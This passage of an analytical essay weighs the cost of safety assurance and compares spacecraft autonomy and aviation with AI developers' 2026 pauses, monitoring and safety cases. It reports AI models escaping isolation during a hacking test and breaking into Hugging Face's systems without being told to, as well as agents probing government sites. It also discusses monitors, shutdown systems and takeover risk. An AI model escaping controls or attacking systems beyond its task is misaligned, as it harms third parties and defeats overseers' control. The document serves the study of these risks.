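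The screens may not have caused the extra deaths. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) explains that owners used the two groups of airplanes differently. Airplanes with conventional instruments were used more for flight training, where accidents often happen at low speed during takeoff or landing. Those with glass cockpits made longer trips and flew more often in poor visibility, where accidents are more likely to be fatal. But their pilots were generally more experienced and better qualified, which should have helped.

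Training was also a problem, because the FAA's knowledge tests for pilots did not cover the new displays, which could fail in unfamiliar ways. In one accident, a blocked air-pressure tube left the pilot of a glass-cockpit aircraft without airspeed, altitude or rate-of-climb readings, and the display didn't show why. In a conventional cockpit, the blockage would have disabled only the airspeed indicator. A larger study reported by General Aviation News (2012) followed more than 20,000 aircraft. David Jack Kenny, who managed safety analysis at the institute that published it, concluded that the type of aircraft and the way people flew it mattered much more than the instruments.

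The FAA's later changes to its approval rules did not cause the spread of glass cockpits, so the NTSB's study does not test those changes. But it weakens the assumption that wider use of safety technology is enough to make people safer. People may take on harder tasks with the new equipment, or fail to understand it. If so, the real value of *p* in the three-way choice may be higher than the tests suggested.

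### How the tax changes over time

The cost of assurance may rise or fall as a technology develops, but the three-way choice treats it as fixed. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares how much a technology's developers need to spend on safety with how much they spend on capability. A 10% tax means spending $10 on safety for every $100 spent on capability.

Some safety problems are what Cotton-Barratt calls "once-and-done". After engineers learned to make buildings from fire-resistant materials, they could use the same solution in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Other problems, such as computer security, need continual work because new systems create new ways to attack them. Many technologies have both kinds of problem, so the safety tax peaks while people do the basic safety research and later settles at a lower level.

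Cotton-Barratt suggests that how hard it is to get developers to accept the safety tax depends on how high the tax peaks, how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and how high the tax remains afterwards, probably in that order of importance. A sudden peak is difficult because developers may have to put almost all their new effort into safety for a while. A high tax that lasts briefly may be easier to accept than one that continues for years.

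Remote Agent required both one-time and recurring verification work. Its team hoped the reasoning engines would need little verification after the first time, but a domain model had to be checked for each new spacecraft.

A fall in the safety tax can lead a developer that was waiting to adopt the checked system. In the illustrative example, the developer with 1,000 at stake waits when assurance costs 35, but will use the checked system once the cost falls below 30. Somebody has to do the work that lowers the cost, and after 1999 no science mission had much reason to pay for it. The peak in the tax is more dangerous when a developer has only 200 at stake, because that developer will use the less checked system until assurance costs less than 10, and the harm may happen before then.

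It may also be unclear how much a given amount of spending will improve safety. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and the curves are far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In that case, spending 10% on safety might be plenty or far too little. Remote Agent's managers faced the same uncertainty on a small scale.

### When developers do not buy the most safety for the money

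All these calculations assume that money spent on assurance makes failure less likely. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examines when this assumption is reasonable. In the simplest case, a developer cares about the right risks but is in a hurry. It chooses the measures that reduce risk most for their cost, so both of Christiano's remedies work. Cheaper techniques let it reduce risk further with the same budget, and a larger safety budget lets it use more of them.

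Much the same can happen when the developer cares less about safety but gives way to people who care more. For example, valued employees might threaten to leave unless the company adopts some safety measures. If the company sets a limit on the total cost and lets these employees choose the measures, they will choose the ones they think most effective.

The tradeoff no longer holds when a developer is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or staff who have different ideas about what is dangerous, because the developer then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Measures that are easy to explain and verify may win over more effective ones, and a better safety technique may go unused because nobody outside the company is asking for it. A rule that limited the total risk would avoid this problem, since developers could find the cheapest way to comply. Shlegeris doubts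 that such a rule would work for AI companies. He expects their systems to carry such a high risk of AI takeover that regulators who agreed with him would take much more drastic action.

Spaceflight has milder versions of the problem. A project could spend a lot on satisfying reviewers who favour flight heritage, or on NASA's required tests of safety-critical code, without making its autonomy much safer.

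This adds a fourth option. Suppose a rule bans less checked systems, but a developer can spend 5 on assurance that looks convincing and doesn't reduce the 6% chance of failure. With 200 at stake, the developer gets 100 − 12 − 5 = 83 from superficial checking, compared with 78 from spending 20 on thorough checking. The ban would then move the developer from an openly less checked system to one that only appears safe.

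It can be hard to tell thorough checking from superficial checking by the paperwork, as light-sport aircraft show. Manufacturers certify that their own aircraft meet the industry standards. The FAA assessed 14 manufacturers and reported in 2010 that most could not fully substantiate their statements. That doesn't mean the aircraft were unsafe, and they have had a lower accident rate than amateur-built ones. But the FAA concluded that it needed to be more involved than it had planned, and set up regular audits. In the example, thorough checking would again be the better choice if an audit raised the cost of superficial checking from 5 to more than 10.

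## How far the spaceflight record applies to AI developers

NASA's project managers usually waited to adopt autonomy software because a failure could destroy their spacecraft and their existing methods were good enough. Both reasons are weaker for AI developers, who also have close rivals, replace their products often, and can't fully describe how those products should behave.

### Who bears the loss, and who can afford to wait

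When new software destroys a spacecraft, most of the loss falls on the agency that chose to fly it, but an AI failure can harm people who had no part in the decision to run the system. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced to show the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target that company.

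In a passage quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6–12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer would probably pay only part of such a loss, which favours displacement.

Waiting is also harder for an AI company. A mission without an on-board planner still had a ground team that worked as well as before. A company that holds back a new model can keep selling its old ones, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports Anthropic did, but the old models lose value as rivals release better ones. A company may therefore tolerate a delay of a few weeks but be ruined by one of two years.

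If a NASA mission turned down a planner, usually nobody flew one in its place, but if an AI company waits, its competitors can carry on. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so one company's delay may lead to displacement across the industry. Anthropic has used this argument against pausing alone. Downes quotes the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

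A developer may also believe that its rivals are more dangerous than it is. Redwood Research distinguishes the risk that a developer's own AI causes a catastrophe from the risk that other people cause one while the developer holds back. One commenter on Amodei's essay supposed, as a rough illustration, that things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads and a 60% chance if anyone else does. On those figures, the chance of disaster doubles from 20% to 40% if the careful company stops and a rival takes its place. The reasoning is valid, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, in which case none will stop. Space project managers had no comparable reason to fly a planner they did not trust.

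Some AI failures can be undone, unlike the loss of a spacecraft. If a chatbot gives bad advice, its developer can correct it and still has a working product. Light checking followed by quick repairs can be sensible for such failures, as it was for SpaceX's booster landings. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and may be unable to reverse the damage from a large cyberattack. Experience with small failures is therefore a poor guide to how much checking is needed to prevent large ones.

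AI products also change quickly. Much of the evidence about Remote Agent lost its value when engineers rewrote the code or needed a new domain model, and AI developers have a similar problem with each new model. Suppose thorough checking takes three months. That is a quarter of the useful life of a model that stays competitive for a year, but half the life of one that lasts six months. Frequent releases therefore make checking more expensive relative to what a product earns. AI developers do get far more experience with their systems than two runs on Deep Space 1 could provide, because very large numbers of people use each model. But most of that experience comes after release, and the next model may behave differently.

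### Can anyone write the specification?

Engineers could check Remote Agent's plans against flight rules. A general-purpose AI has no equally complete set of rules, and researchers disagree about whether writing one would help.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers could succeed by adopting safety practices common in other engineering fields. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise smart people had made. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody in the field was saying "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". He imagined hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, how a system should behave and how much error was acceptable.

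Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance systems and part of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He did not work on those projects directly and does not claim to be an expert in them. By his account, engineers who build such things rely on the following:

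1. They know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters.
2. They know what conditions it will face, including heat, vibration and deliberate attack.
3. They understand it well enough to predict from the properties of its parts that it will work.
4. They compare those predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce detailed measurements, so a mismatch can reveal something the engineers had overlooked.
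5. They test the whole device in realistic conditions if they can.

The fourth item requires more than passing a list of tests. Meeting its 13 flight objectives, for instance, showed that Remote Agent could do certain things, but not that its developers could predict its behaviour in detail. They were surprised by how much the planner backtracked on the first day.

Byrnes argues that general AI fails the first requirement. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Bezos should run a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An AI doing similar work would be valuable largely because it did things its owners had not thought of. By contrast, an engineer can specify that a sensor must report a certain quantity at fixed intervals, within a given margin of error.

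Yet Byrnes also considers these practices the bare minimum. The Parker Solar Probe's instruments could not be tested in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand and had to work the first time they got there. He thinks the same will be true of the first AI systems that can seize power irreversibly. A useful specification would presumably describe an AI's motives or disposition instead of its individual actions, but he does not know how to write or test one. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture or time to do this kind of engineering, or that they generally even want to.

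Byrnes and Achiam both want AI to meet a high engineering standard, but they disagree about whether a long description of good behaviour helps meet it. One reply to Byrnes notes that safety staff already write such descriptions for chatbots, covering requests for help with biological weapons, medical questions and much else. The documents grow as the models become more capable. This supports Achiam for present products, but Byrnes's argument is about systems whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

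#### Forbidding bad outcomes

Listing what an AI must not do may be easier than specifying its every move. Laws already restrict people this way while leaving them free to start unusual businesses. Byrnes answers that a capable AI that follows only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list, and that one that reliably follows their spirit would need only a single instruction not to do bad things.

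This seems hasty. A detailed list can settle cases where well-meaning people disagree about what counts as bad, and it gives outsiders something to check. But Byrnes is right that making the list longer does not motivate an AI to obey it.

Another reply draws on Nancy Leveson's work on preventing industrial accidents. In this approach, engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states in which those outcomes become possible. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, they prevent the state "outside during a thunderstorm" and need not predict each bolt.

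OpenAI now does something similar. Its most capable models have no live internet access during training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This rule doesn't require knowing what a model would do online, but it does require the isolation to work, and the isolation failed in the Hugging Face incident. The rule also can't protect people from an AI whose job requires the internet, such as one running a company.

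#### Making narrow tasks reliable

One commenter suggested aiming for very high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as making a model resist a particular kind of attack 99.99% of the time. The spaceflight record somewhat supports this, since missions repeatedly adopted software that did one job within firm limits.

Byrnes compares the proposal to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car may be almost perfectly reliable there and still fail at speed in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become very reliable at a specific task in familiar conditions. But they can go wrong in strange situations, and nobody had yet made one that users could not trick into breaking its rules. Rover software avoided much of this problem because people restricted its job, but AI companies have a strong commercial reason to sell systems that can handle almost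 anything.

Byrnes thinks gradual progress does not remove the difficulty either. Developers can test each slightly better model in a safe environment, but no such environment resembles a world in which millions of very capable AIs can coordinate and invent new technologies.

Another reply is to have many AIs check each other, as engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each of two checkers misses one dangerous action in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But two copies of the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they had the same training. DART's collision-avoidance system had a similar weakness in 2005, because it shared the spacecraft's faulty navigation.

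### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did slow some of their work in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

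Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger safeguards before release. Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own in August.

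OpenAI paused training again in September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company made the decision hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. The pause therefore seems to have begun several days before the public heard about it.

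OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then proposed requiring structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning on the company's most capable models. Ideally these would become safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, partly because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. By November it had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model could move from research to staff use, and from there to the public. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that OpenAI had also invited four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

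On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

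#### Were these delays?

Both companies kept their existing products and put off new ones while they improved their safeguards, so both cases count as delay. But OpenAI paused only after a model it was running without adequate controls had caused harm. Anthropic's decision is closer to those of NASA's managers, who mostly held back before anything went wrong.

The delays were also short and stopped only part of the work. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Using a model of future AI progress, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours much longer pauses, estimates that the six-week delay would put back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

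Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. The group predicts that if the company kept this up while AI progress accelerated, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60–90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5–5 months, respectively. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they delay the use of each new model to build the next.

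Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably expose it. Moving 100 people to other projects suggests that Anthropic did give something up, but to measure how much, we would need to know what it would otherwise have done.

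In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who writes about technology and politics, objects more broadly that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also rejects the comparison between outside monitors at AI companies and banking regulators, because banks obey regulators who can impose serious penalties. NASA's reviewers could stop a project, which a voluntary assessor may be unable to do.

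Amodei answers that companies can also compete on safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, the recruiting advantage would at least partly make up for the resources a company spends on checking. His evidence is his own experience, and he admits that the method works best for the leading company, whose efforts to stay ahead also speed up the whole field.

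The companies do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. OpenAI wants governments to change the incentives and help developers coordinate. Amodei wants laws to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to slow the use of AI to improve AI. But he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

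Much of their disagreement is about how long adequate checking would take. A company that can make a model safe enough in six weeks may well wait. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about what it would do if safety took five years, since none came close to testing that.

### Where less checked AI could take over

Displacement could happen inside a company before the public sees anything. Spacecraft software does little useful work until launch, and Remote Agent's failure on a testbed harmed nobody. An AI model, however, can write code and do research as soon as it is trained. If a company faces strict rules about release, it can keep the model to itself and use it with fewer safeguards. In November, Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, but a ban on release does not limit internal use. Anthropic's 14-day wait does limit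 internal use for one important purpose, and OpenAI's review before staff may use a model covers other purposes.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a model can do harm at this stage, but not that the cost of safety was to blame. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If he is right, the cause was overconfidence, and cheaper monitoring might not have helped.

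People who find a company's restrictions too tight could also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and retrain to remove its safeguards. They would give up some capability, though perhaps not much. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. To measure this displacement, we would need to know what users of open-weight models would have chosen if the restricted models had been easier to use. Download counts are not enough, because people also choose open-weight models for their price or to keep their data private.

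The same problem affects the best-known example of customers choosing less restricted AI. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes how OpenAI launched its image generator, DALL·E 2, with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two competitors with fewer safeguards, became more widely used. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

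Leike also explains that customers might leave quickly because many businesses reach a language model through a programming interface and can easily change suppliers. Even a 10% performance tax might drive many of them away in the long run. A space mission could not replace its ground team with a competitor's as easily.

The DALL·E 2 case dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence of how many customers would switch today. The 2026 pauses do not test this either, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling the models their customers already used. A better study would track customers before and after a company tightened its safeguards and compare them with customers of a company that had not. It would also have to record where departing customers went, because someone who moves to an equally careful supplier, or stops using AI for the task, has not adopted a less thoroughly checked system.

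### What the safety tax costs now

OpenAI has put a figure on one part of the tax, the computing used by its new monitoring. The monitoring examines every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the computing required, so OpenAI could do about 17% less work with the same total supply.

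OpenAI required the monitoring for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, and for Astra whenever it used tools. By August it had therefore accepted a tax twice as high as the one Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Leike was concerned with what customers pay for, while much of OpenAI's monitoring happens during training, where customers would notice it only through higher prices or slower progress.

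Safety training can also reduce a model's abilities, which is a separate issue from monitoring. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, its scores fell on some standard tests of translation and question answering. Mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the loss. Alignment training has sometimes improved a model's scores. These results show that the tax can be small or even negative, but they come from models far less capable than those of 2026 and do not include the effect of refusing legitimate requests.

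The safety tax may rise as models improve. Leike warned that OpenAI's existing alignment methods would eventually stop working. People can rate a chatbot's answers only while they can tell a good answer from a bad one. For harder tasks, they will need AI to help evaluate the answers, and developers will have to make sure this AI is trustworthy too.

Leike's arithmetic suggests that developers could afford even a very high safety tax on AI systems that do alignment work. If these systems could do all the alignment work for a new model at 1% of its development cost, and making them safe enough to trust raised the cost of that work by 1,000%, the work would still cost only 11% of the model's development cost. This holds only if the tax does not keep growing from one generation of models to the next.

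Very high reliability could be much more expensive. A commenter on Byrnes's essay who had worked on large cloud-computing systems wrote that once a system is 99.9% reliable, each further improvement costs far more than the one before. Developers also have to leave out features that are too complicated to check, and they work more slowly because they must test every change more thoroughly. An AI company that did this would give up much of what makes its product attractive.

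### Cheaper proofs, and what they prove

The labor needed to check ordinary software is falling. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that, in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs. Such work used to take experts years; the proof for seL4, the core program of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

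We can't calculate the saving from those two numbers because the seL4 proof shows that the program meets a detailed specification, whereas the new proofs cover selected security properties. One shows that test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. It applies only to single-threaded programs, so a proof of that kind would not have ruled out Remote Agent's deadlock, which arose between two threads. Still, 123 libraries is far more than experts could have covered by hand in a short time, and many spacecraft and AI companies depend on code of this sort.

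These proofs are possible because people can state precisely what counts as a memory error and the meaning of each line of code is fixed. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training. Claude might prove that the program running a model multiplies those numbers correctly, but this wouldn't show whether the model is honest, because the same program could run a deceptive one. Remote Agent's domain model raised the same problem on a smaller scale, but its engineers had written it themselves and could read it.

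Proofs could do more for the software that isolates an AI model, records its actions and shuts it down. Models have already escaped from isolation once, and this software is mostly ordinary code. OpenAI, for example, has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A proof might show that the system always passes on the order, as long as the hardware works as expected. A person or monitor would still have to notice that the model was doing something wrong and give the order in time.
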